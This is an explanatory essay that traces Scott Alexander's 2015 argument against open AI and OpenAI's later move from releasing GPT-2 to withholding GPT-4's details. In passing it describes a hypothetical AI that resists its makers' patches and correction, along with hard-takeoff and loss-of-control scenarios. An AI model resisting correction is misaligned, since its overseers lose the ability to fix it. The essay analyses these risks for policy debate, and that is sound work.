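# Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" and OpenAI's later turn away from openness

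## What the 2015 post argued and what it forecast

*Should AI Be Open?* is an essay that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published on his site Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015. Six days earlier, a group of Silicon Valley engineers and investors had announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that meant to build advanced artificial intelligence and share it with everyone. Alexander argued that sharing it could end the human race. OpenAI's founders were discussing the essay within weeks, and the company later withheld one language model and then most of the technical details of another. Whether Alexander predicted this change depends on what he claimed, which was narrower and stranger than the usual summary that compares sharing AI to handing out nuclear weapons.

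### What OpenAI promised

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Its backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish or promise that OpenAI would release a finished system.

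Altman and Musk, the co-chairs, went much further the same day in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and added that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Musk said he preferred many AIs to a small number. Levy then asked whether this would empower a user like Dr. Evil, the film villain. Musk replied that the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, so if many people had AIs, they would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

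"Open" can mean four things here. A laboratory can publish its research so that others can learn the method. It can release source code, the programs that train and run a model. It can release a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter a copy, and the laboratory cannot take the weights back. Or it can let the public use a model that stays on the laboratory's own computers, where the laboratory can watch for abuse and cut people off. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" AI a flawed premise inherited from open-source software, because different parties control different components of an AI system.

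Altman combined at least two of these meanings when he said "open source and useable by everyone", and Alexander did not separate them either. His careless researcher downloads "the plans" in one place, which sounds like published research, and "the program" in another, which means code and, in today's terms, weights. His argument does not cover public use of a model that its maker hosts.

### The home-made bomb and the two doctors

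Alexander opens with a parable. H. G. Wells predicted atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In the parable, some members of the elite take Wells seriously and fear that the first country to get the bomb will rule the world. In 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project and learn that a bomb needs uranium, and that one country could control the supply of it. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts. Unless it is built exactly right, it tends to explode on the workbench and destroy the hemisphere. The elites, pleased that nobody can now monopolise atomic weapons, send instructions to every household, and the world ends within a week.

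People in this story die because amateurs make mistakes, not because anyone attacks them. Alexander says explicitly that murderers are not his main concern. If Dr. Evil got hold of a superintelligent AI and could use it, he says, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since somebody would have managed to control it. The one-line version of the essay, that open AI is like giving everyone nuclear weapons, suggests a fear of murderers, and Alexander partly invites that reading when he writes later in the essay that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

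Alexander replaces Dr. Evil with a race between two researchers. He credits the idea to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set out the case for worrying about advanced AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and would win a fair race by skipping years of testing. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, so that she would finish first despite the delay. If she publishes what she has learned, she loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can start from her results and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

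Alexander sees making AI findings open source as a trade-off. It prevents anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI, but it lets the most careless person in the world determine how fast AI research moves. He thinks the benefit is real only if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, and most of the essay is about why these conditions may not hold.

### Two premises: hard takeoff and hard control

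A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to vastly superhuman AI that happens too fast for people to react. Alexander gives the example of an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun.

His main evidence comes from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggests that if intelligence were scored by the evolutionary work it required, nematodes might score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100, so nearly every difference people care about would fall near the top of the scale. He also thinks human intelligence is limited mostly by trivial things that don't constrain computers, such as how large a head fits through the birth canal. Once researchers have the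 principles for a cow-level mind, they might reach a human-level one by changing a single line of code to raise the number of simulated neurons, and superintelligence by adding one more zero to that number.

Readers questioned these analogies straight away. A commenter called Gbdub pointed out that if brain size were all that mattered, whales would have a space programme, and that adding neurons to a cow's brain might produce only a very smart cow.

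The other premise is that the control problem, making a very capable AI do what its makers intend, is hard. People who discuss who will "use" AI assume that someone can. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which has a simple task, excellent engineers and tens of millions of daily testers, but still occasionally routes a driver over a cliff. Google patches such errors, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. An AI with the wrong goal would have no more reason to give it up than humans would have to accept correction from aliens who said people were meant to eat their children.

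A commenter named Daniel made what seems to be the best case for publishing research under this premise. He argued that if bugs get worse as AI gets smarter, open work on AI as smart as a rat will reveal the trend, and everyone will know to be alarmed. Alexander replied that some failures appear only at the highest levels of intelligence. His example was the desire for sex, which evolved because it led animals to reproduce. That worked for flatworms, rats and monkeys, but then humans invented contraception, which nobody would have predicted from studying rats.

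### What follows if a premise fails

The conclusion needs both premises, and Alexander says so, though he never lays out all the combinations. They come to this:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Many similar AIs; the worry is who controls them, and OpenAI's plan "makes the most sense" | Alexander does not discuss this case |
| **Hard takeoff** | Dr. Evil becomes a real danger, so nobody should give him the research | The most careless builder may kill everyone |

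In a hard takeoff, the reason for secrecy depends on how hard AI is to control. If control is easy, the danger is misuse, meaning harm by people whose AI works exactly as they want. If control is hard, the danger is an accident.

The empty cell is awkward for the essay because part of Alexander's case that control is hard depends on speed. If AI goes quickly from cow-level to superhuman intelligence, developers can learn little about the superhuman system by testing the cow-level one. If progress is slower, they can test at every stage. A careless rival with the same code would still be a hazard, so there might still be an argument for secrecy, but it would need different reasoning about how bad each failure would be and how fast others could respond.

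Alexander then argues that concentrated power, which OpenAI was trying to prevent, is not as bad as the risk of extinction. In response to the fear that one company will dominate AI, he points out that Microsoft dominated operating systems until Apple and Google outcompeted it. The rich might get better AI, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and he does not think "rich people get premium versions of things" belongs on the same scale as the end of humanity. He expects regulators to confront a company that grows too strong. An AI user could overpower the government only if the AI improved too fast for the government to notice, which would again be a hard takeoff. He would prefer constitutional government to a secret Google takeover of the world, but he can think of worse rulers than Larry Page.

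This part of the argument has aged less well than the rest, because Alexander compares only the sizes of the losses. Let *p* be the amount by which open publication raises the chance of extinction, and *q* the amount by which it lowers the chance of some lasting tyranny. Publication does more harm than good when *p* times the loss from extinction exceeds *q* times the loss from tyranny. Alexander argues at length that extinction is the far greater loss, but he puts no number on *p*. Since *p* is small unless a hard takeoff and a hard control problem are both reasonably likely, the argument still depends on those two premises.

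### Forecasts, hopes and silences

The essay ends by asking why people who worried about AI risk, as Musk, Altman and Thiel did, would back an open AI project, especially when several of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom. Alexander hoped that they knew something he did not or, failing that, that they had made a simple error, since such people "don't let errors go uncorrected for long". But he feared a race, because people in the field had given him the impression that competition between AI teams was heating up faster than anyone had expected. In that light, OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", a gamble by a Dr. Good who could not otherwise keep up. He was left hoping that its leaders would not skimp on safety research and would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

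Very little of what "Should AI Be Open?" says about OpenAI's future is prediction. Alexander argued that OpenAI should not publish its research and code openly, and he reported that an AI race was already under way. He hoped that OpenAI would keep some of its work secret and, less directly, that it would change its mind about openness.

Alexander did not predict that OpenAI would turn away from openness, that it would become a business, or that commercial pressure would give it a reason to keep secrets. He quotes Altman's explanation, from Levy's interview, that OpenAI could pursue the good of humanity "because we are not a for-profit company, like a Google", but does not comment on it. He also does not discuss the harm people might do with weak AI that works as intended, such as by forging text or producing spam.

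### An earlier and more confident version

The text now on Slate Star Codex differs from the one readers saw in December 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reposted Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) under the date of 17 December, and its copy differs from the current text in dozens of small ways and one large one. In the Institute's copy, after setting out the trade-off, Alexander writes "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", one where AI goes from below human level to above it very quickly and is very hard to control. In the current text, he only raises this as a possibility, asking "what if" AI does not improve gradually and people cannot easily control it.

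The Institute's copy almost certainly preserves the earlier wording. The first reader comment under the current post quotes a sentence about Wells that now appears only in that copy, so the commenter must have seen it on Slate Star Codex. Another blog's excerpt from *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), posted on 26 December, also has the older sentences.

Most of the other changes are polish. The cow-level AI originally solved P = NP and now proves the Riemann hypothesis, and Alexander was "terrified" but is now "scared". He also strengthened a claim, first writing that a hard takeoff made OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic" and later that the strategy "stops being useful". But the change from "I think" to "what if" affects how readers judge his forecast. In 2015 he stated a belief about how AI would develop, which later events can support or contradict. A reader who knows only the current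 text will find a hypothetical and may think he was more cautious than he was.

### The replies of 2016 and 2017

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave the most direct answer, rejecting the hard takeoff. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) argued that the first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions have, and that the winner of the race would already be using it efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden leap. Knowledge also takes time to gather, because a system has to interact with the world to get it. Hibbard objected to the idea of simply adding neurons because, in mammals, the number of connections per neuron rises with brain volume, so each increase in size takes more resources than the one before.

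Hibbard also criticized the essay's reliance on government to restrain a powerful company. He wrote that AI's complexity makes it an ideal candidate for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good is good, and he wanted public pressure for transparency to keep her honest. Alexander's parable has no answer to this, since it assumes that Dr. Good is careful and will stay so.

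Bostrom was more favorable to openness than his role in Alexander's essay would suggest. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) judged that publishing research and code would probably do good in the near term, but worried about the final stage before superintelligence. If a working control method takes six months longer to build than the AI itself, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it and still be first. But if all its rivals have the same code, waiting could let them overtake it, and with enough rivals, at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The danger is the same as in Alexander's Dr. Amoral scenario, but it comes from a close race, so it doesn't require an AI that goes from cow-level to superhuman in a month. Bostrom also doubted Altman's argument that there is safety in numbers, because AIs built from the same shared code might all have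 the same flaw.

Bostrom then raised a possibility that Alexander had not, which was that a project could start open and close later, gaining the early benefits of openness while avoiding the later danger. But people want openness partly as a guarantee that nobody will monopolise advanced AI, and a policy that its owner can reverse doesn't provide one. Bostrom made no forecast about OpenAI, but the option he described fits the company's later course better than anything in *Should AI Be Open?*

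Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, cited Alexander's essay in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) and proposed separate rules for different kinds of information. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because rebuilding a system from a paper is hard. She wrote that releasing all the code for an AGI, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would be "extremely unsafe", but she thought releasing none would also be a mistake. She suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines the system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them.

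By 2017 some critics objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its publications. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had once had a lead comfortable enough to let it slow down near the end. He argued that a credible rival took that away, and that a rival that published its results would help create more rivals. He referred readers to Alexander and Bostrom for the details. Like Alexander, he made his argument conditional, in his case on OpenAI's research being on the path to superintelligence, and he thought it probably was not. If it was not, he considered publishing better than not publishing, but objected that OpenAI drew money and attention away from safety work.

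The money he had in mind came from a foundation that shared some of Alexander's doubts. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, as part of a partnership that also gave the foundation's executive director a seat on OpenAI's board. Its write-up lists *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources. The foundation explained that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material more in line with that view, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

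## The staged release of GPT-2 and its aftermath, 2018 to 2021

In April 2018 OpenAI issued a Charter, a short statement of principles, in which it said that it then published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The clause is about published research and sets no rule for code or weights. It also falls short of the process for holding back results that Alexander had hoped for, because OpenAI did not say which results it would withhold or who would decide.

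The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A laboratory that wants to lead also has a competitive reason to keep results from its rivals, but OpenAI cited only safety and security.

### Nine months and four models

OpenAI quoted the clause in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, and poor results on technical ones. The model sometimes described fires burning under water. On the Winograd Schema Challenge,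 a test of common-sense reading, it set a machine record of about 71%, while people score above 92%.

There were four sizes of GPT-2, measured in parameters, which is another word for weights. OpenAI released the smallest first:

| Date in 2019 | Weights released | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion |
| May | 345 million | 762 million and 1.5 billion, except to selected partners |
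| 20 August | 762 million | 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | None |

These are the sizes OpenAI gave at first; later sources give 124 million for the smallest and 774 million for the third.

In February OpenAI had no public timetable for the larger models and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release", explaining that the intervals would give people time to study each model and the effects of its release. Partners in AI and security research received the two largest models early. OpenAI also published a collection of text generated by all four models so that researchers could work on detecting such text.

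OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages. They could do all of this with a weak model that worked as they wanted, whereas Alexander's essay was about a superhuman AI that nobody controls. OpenAI's reasoning did not use his two premises, a hard takeoff and a hard control problem. Someone could reject both and still want to keep GPT-2 from spammers. Accepting them would not have required withholding GPT-2 either, since one could think it too weak to matter.

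The two arguments also support keeping different things secret. OpenAI withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the dataset, but it published a technical paper describing the method. It also said that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and that it expected further gains from more computing power. Withholding the weights makes sense against spammers, who want a finished model and probably can't build one. Alexander's Dr. Amoral can build a model and wants to know what works, so the paper, which OpenAI published on the first day, would be more useful to him than what it withheld.

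OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2, but wrote in February that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. By August it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's six-month report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of those groups also chose staged release. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also records that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and withheld its large versions.

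The August report found no malicious use of the versions then available, although OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. In November OpenAI said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full model. These findings are weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary, because the public had only had the smaller versions and people who use a model to write spam seldom disclose it. They also do not show that the delay prevented anything. Other developers had released larger language models by then, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says it kept to the plan for a different reason, to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

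### "Too dangerous to release"

In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", described its release decision as an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often attribute to OpenAI. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, traced the phrase to a flurry of media coverage about AI research in general.

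The paraphrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of harm. But it presents an uncertain judgement about spam and fake news as a confident judgement that the model was dangerous, which makes the decision seem much closer to Alexander's comparison with nuclear weapons than it was.

Zhang wanted OpenAI to release the model. Several laboratories had been training larger and larger language models, so another impressive result from OpenAI did not surprise him, and he thought that only the refusal to release the model made the announcement special. Others who favored release pointed out that Photoshop had also made fakery easier. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It called weighing the misuse of released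 models "the only sustainable path to progress in AI research".

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), mainly because he thought that side had received little thoughtful attention, but he said he was not ready to answer whether OpenAI should have released the model. He began with OpenAI's own wording about deceptive text "at scale". Scale is the right focus, because people had always been able to write spam and false news by hand. GPT-2 might make such text cheaper to produce, and neither side had a good measurement of how much that would add to the harm.

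Some critics objected more to how OpenAI had acted than to what it had decided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticized it for hinting at dangers without substantiating them. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A former OpenAI intern addressed that charge in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). In late 2016 he had searched his own dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence, so GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him. He expected that researchers would sooner or later build something people could use maliciously, and asked whether they should wait until then to decide how to handle it.

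### The student who built a copy

That question decided the best-documented case of the year, that of Connor Leahy, a student who tried to build his own version of the largest GPT-2. He used free computing time from Google and spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July 2019, explained his reasons at length, and asked anyone who disagreed to try to persuade him not to.

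*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI risk, describes what happened next and is named after Leahy's second essay. Three OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour. He came away with more respect for their reasoning but still meant to publish. He changed his mind after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the control problem. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he was persuaded by the thought that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and that "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms before that happens". He wrote that if researchers penalised anyone who delayed a release out of caution, the result would be a race to the bottom.

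This is much closer to Alexander's argument than OpenAI's worry about spam was. The LessWrong post connects Leahy's choice to what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Alexander had made nearly the same complaint about open research, which he thought let the most careless person set the pace.

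But the case was an easy test of the norm, because Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released, and publishing it would have helped spammers very little. One commenter called the decision not to publish purely symbolic and suspected that attention from high-status people had done much to persuade Leahy. The post's author replied that an hour with OpenAI's staff had not changed Leahy's decision, which counts against the simplest version of that theory.

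*Should AI Be Open?* is hard to find in the 2019 dispute. The LessWrong post mentions two newer pieces by Alexander, both about GPT-2, but not the 2015 essay, even though LessWrong readers were among the people most likely to know it. OpenAI compared its decision to debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity. The essay's reputation for predicting OpenAI's turn from openness seems to have come later, since anyone who already saw it that way would have had an obvious reason to bring it up during this dispute.

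### GPT-3 and the LessWrong thread

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model, GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about the model but did not release the weights. From June 2020, it let approved users send text to the model, which ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could stop abuse more easily this way than after releasing the weights.

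The last of these reasons concerns safety, and specifically misuse again. The commercial reason was new. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2. Alexander's argument against openness applies not to hosted access but to the GPT-3 paper, which showed every competitor how much a language model could gain from size alone.

That complaint came up in 2021, in the LessWrong thread *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written on Twitter that launching OpenAI did so much harm that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. One user defended the claim by arguing that OpenAI had intensified the race between AI developers, and called the ideal of openness a "Terrible idea, for reasons various people (e.g. Scott Alexander) said at the time." The user could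 not recall the title of Alexander's post, but a link to *Should AI Be Open?* appeared further down the thread.

The user summarized the essay from memory as saying that giving everyone AI before anyone has solved alignment, roughly the control problem, amounts to killing ourselves. This summary is fair to one premise but omits the other, the hard takeoff. The user also treated the essay as a correct argument that people had ignored, not as a forecast that had come true. Nothing had happened by 2021 that could test a claim about superhuman AI.

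The user cited OpenAI's effect on the AI race as evidence, arguing that it had encouraged a belief that researchers should publish their methods and even their weights. This belief would put pressure on laboratories to share at the worst possible time. The user also argued that OpenAI had drawn in new competitors by making GPT technology and scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its performance, public knowledge. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* had made the same complaint about new competitors in 2017. The user conceded that a race might have been inevitable and was not confident that open AI was bad on balance.

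Another user, apparently Dirichlet-to-Neumann, thought that publishing research and weights could slow a race. A developer that doesn't know how far ahead its rivals are has to hurry, but if they always publish, it knows it can catch up within weeks or months, so it has time to work on safety. The user compared this to the arms-reduction treaties between the United States and Russia, which depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions, and added that rivals could not build such trust at the last minute.

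The first user agreed that leading developers should share information with one another as they approached AGI, but objected that publishing it would bring in many more contenders. This seems right, since the treaties let two governments inspect each other's weapons without requiring either to publish designs. But private sharing needs a group of developers that already trust one another, and nobody in the thread explained how competing companies would form one.

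A supporter of free and open-source AI used the nuclear comparison to argue for openness, noting that atomic bombs have been used in war only when one country had a monopoly on them. The first user replied that AI differs from bombs because people can make money and save lives with it, so they will find it hard to leave alone. The user added that the more people have AI, the more likely it is that somebody will use it before it is safe.

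By this time OpenAI had mostly abandoned its openness. One user complained that its restrictions on GPT-3 had driven players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, to alternatives based on GPT-J, an open-weight model that some of them ran on their own machines. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a group that Leahy had helped to found in 2020, a year after deciding not to publish his version of GPT-2. The supporter of open-source AI also criticized OpenAI, writing, "The only thing they are publicly releasing is marketing nowadays." The user who had cited Alexander agreed, but thought OpenAI's earlier publications had already done the damage by bringing new developers into the race.

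## GPT-4's withheld details and Sutskever's "we were wrong", 2023

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper that gave the model's size and described how to train one like it. When it announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld most of the research as well as the weights. Alexander had worried more about published research than about anything OpenAI withheld in 2019, so GPT-4 is a better test of his essay than GPT-2.

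### What the technical report left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long and covers GPT-4's performance on dozens of tests, including a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the top 10% of test takers. Only a few sentences describe how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it using people's feedback on its answers. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture (including the number of parameters), hardware, amount of computing, dataset or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without indicating which mattered more.

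OpenAI was just as guarded in the most technical part of the report, which explains how it forecast GPT-4's performance before training finished. It trained much smaller models, some with 10,000 times less computing power, and measured their loss (how badly they predicted text). It then fitted the curve *L(C) = aCᵇ + c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, and extended it to GPT-4. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI did not give the constants, and its graph sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, which hides the real amount. Rivals could learn from this that larger models still improve predictably, but not how to build one.

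OpenAI did release the code for Evals, its software for testing models. It also said it would give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

| | Published research | Weights | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 (2019)** | Method and model sizes | Released in stages over nine months | Anyone could run a copy |
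| **GPT-3 (2020)** | Method and model size | Withheld | Approved users, on OpenAI's computers |
| **GPT-4 (2023)** | Test results and forecasts, but not the size, data or training method | Withheld | Paying customers, on OpenAI's computers |

### "We were wrong"

Three weeks earlier, Altman (2023) had written in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". He said OpenAI had once thought it should release everything, but now wanted to work out how to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. He added that it still open-sourced some things and expected to open-source "more exciting things in the future".

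Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, was blunter in an interview with Vincent that The Verge published the day after the GPT-4 launch, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." People often shorten this to "flat out wrong" and leave out the condition that followed. He said that if you believe, as OpenAI did, that AGI will at some point be "extremely, unbelievably potent", then open-sourcing it does not make sense. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Less than two years later, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI was on "the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

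Vincent had asked about research, but Sutskever answered about open-sourcing, which usually means releasing code and weights. His forecast therefore applies most clearly to those, and it is much less clear whether he thought everyone would also come to oppose publishing papers.

Sutskever told Vincent, however, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for the secrecy about GPT-4 itself. He said the model had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to make, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more later, once it became easy for someone to do great harm with a model. He said OpenAI hid its training data for much the same reason as the number of parameters, because "training data is technology". Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked if OpenAI could rule out pirated material in that data.

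He also conceded that the safety argument for open models had "merit", because people would learn more about a model if more of them could study it. OpenAI's answer was to give certain academic and research institutions access to its systems.

Fortune published its own interview with Sutskever the same day. In *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), he said OpenAI was withholding details primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He again described safety as a reason for secrecy in the future. The article does not include his admission of error, so it gives the impression that OpenAI was mainly protecting a product. The famous quotation from The Verge, read alone, suggests instead that Sutskever had changed his mind about the dangers of AI.

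Six weeks later, at Stanford, an interviewer asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models because of safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he answers that AI was not yet capable enough for safety to be the deciding consideration and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He called open-sourcing weaker models "a great thing" because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but said it would become "obviously irresponsible" at some higher level of capability. He accepted that people could debate where that level was.

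Sutskever ranked the two reasons in the same order in all three conversations. His account is believable partly because it was unflattering. A company accused of betraying its founding ideals would look better if it had done so to protect the public.

### How well this matches Alexander's argument

Sutskever's claim about AGI resembles Alexander's line that AI should no more be open source than nuclear weapons should. Both men base their arguments on how powerful the technology will become, and think OpenAI's original plan overlooked this.

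But Alexander mainly feared an AI that nobody could control, whereas Sutskever talked about the harm someone could do with a model "if one wanted". At Stanford he imagined telling an AI to create a biological research lab, after which it would do the paperwork, rent the space and hire the technicians by itself. That AI does as it is told, so the danger is misuse, which is the Dr. Evil problem. Sutskever did not bring up a hard takeoff or the control problem in the published interviews, although he had discussed a hard takeoff and the difficulty of building safe AI in a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quotes.

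Sutskever's main reason, competition, is not part of Alexander's case for secrecy. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander guessed that competition might explain why OpenAI had chosen openness, since sharing might win a laboratory that was behind the help of academics and open-source programmers. By 2023 OpenAI was ahead and had more to lose by sharing, so competition gave it a reason to hide its work. A reader who used the 2015 essay to forecast OpenAI's behavior would, if anything, have expected fiercer competition to keep it open.

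Whatever its motives, OpenAI also keeps from Dr. Amoral any secret it keeps from its competitors. But motives still matter, because Alexander wanted Dr. Good to keep her lead so that she would have time for testing. There is some evidence that OpenAI used its lead this way. Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment work, told Kahn that it had spent about six months after the initial training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. But a company that keeps secrets to stay ahead of its rivals is also under pressure to release the next model quickly. And if it later finds that giving models away is a better way to compete, it will no longer have that reason for secrecy, however dangerous the models have become.

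### The critics

Most of the complaints in March 2023 concerned faults that GPT-4 already had or might have. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, was among the first to point out the paragraph about withheld details. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that a model picks up the biases of its training data, so people need to know about the data to decide where not to use the model. He did not trust OpenAI to have chosen its data well. For GPT-2, it had selected web pages by their Reddit upvotes, and Nomic had found it very easy to find awful material in a public recreation of that collection.

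Schmidt also suspected that OpenAI was withholding details partly to avoid lawsuits, a reason it had not given. Artists were suing Stability AI, whose image generator had been trained on a public dataset that people could search for their own pictures. Such a case is harder to bring against a company that hides its data. Sutskever did not answer when Vincent asked about pirated material, which fits Schmidt's suspicion but does not confirm it.

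In VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research*, William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, objected that OpenAI had presented its results in the form of an academic paper while giving nobody a way to check them, though he did not mind a company keeping secrets. He thought the paper would set a bad precedent for start-ups with no background in academic research, and he asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Like Sutskever, he thought the main motive was to prevent copying. He said others had copied OpenAI's work faster each time, and companies such as Anthropic had managed it "because they knew what the recipe was".

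This remark supports the mechanism in Alexander's essay better than anything Sutskever said, because it describes a laboratory publishing its methods and competitors catching up as a result. However, Anthropic is a poor example because its founders were former OpenAI employees, who would have known many of the methods without reading about them.

Other researchers were more skeptical of OpenAI's explanation. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who said that anyone with enough resources could do what OpenAI was doing and that the company was "just protecting their place in the market". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought that research on large models was entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI's example. He regretted this, though Alexander's argument in 2015 implies that it would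 be a good development.

Schmidt and Falcon argued that openness makes AI safer because the more people examine a system, the more of its faults they find, and Sutskever partly accepted this. Alexander told the commenter Daniel in 2015 that some failures appear only in much more intelligent systems. But OpenAI cannot rely on that reply when the faults are biased or invented answers, which outsiders could study in GPT-4 straight away.

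In February, before the launch, Elon Musk tweeted that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google, and that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reports the tweet alongside jokes about renaming the company "ClosedAI" and an offer from Stability AI's chief executive to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, attributed the anger to a broken promise. It argued that nobody would have objected to an ordinary company choosing profit, but OpenAI had won its supporters by claiming to be different.

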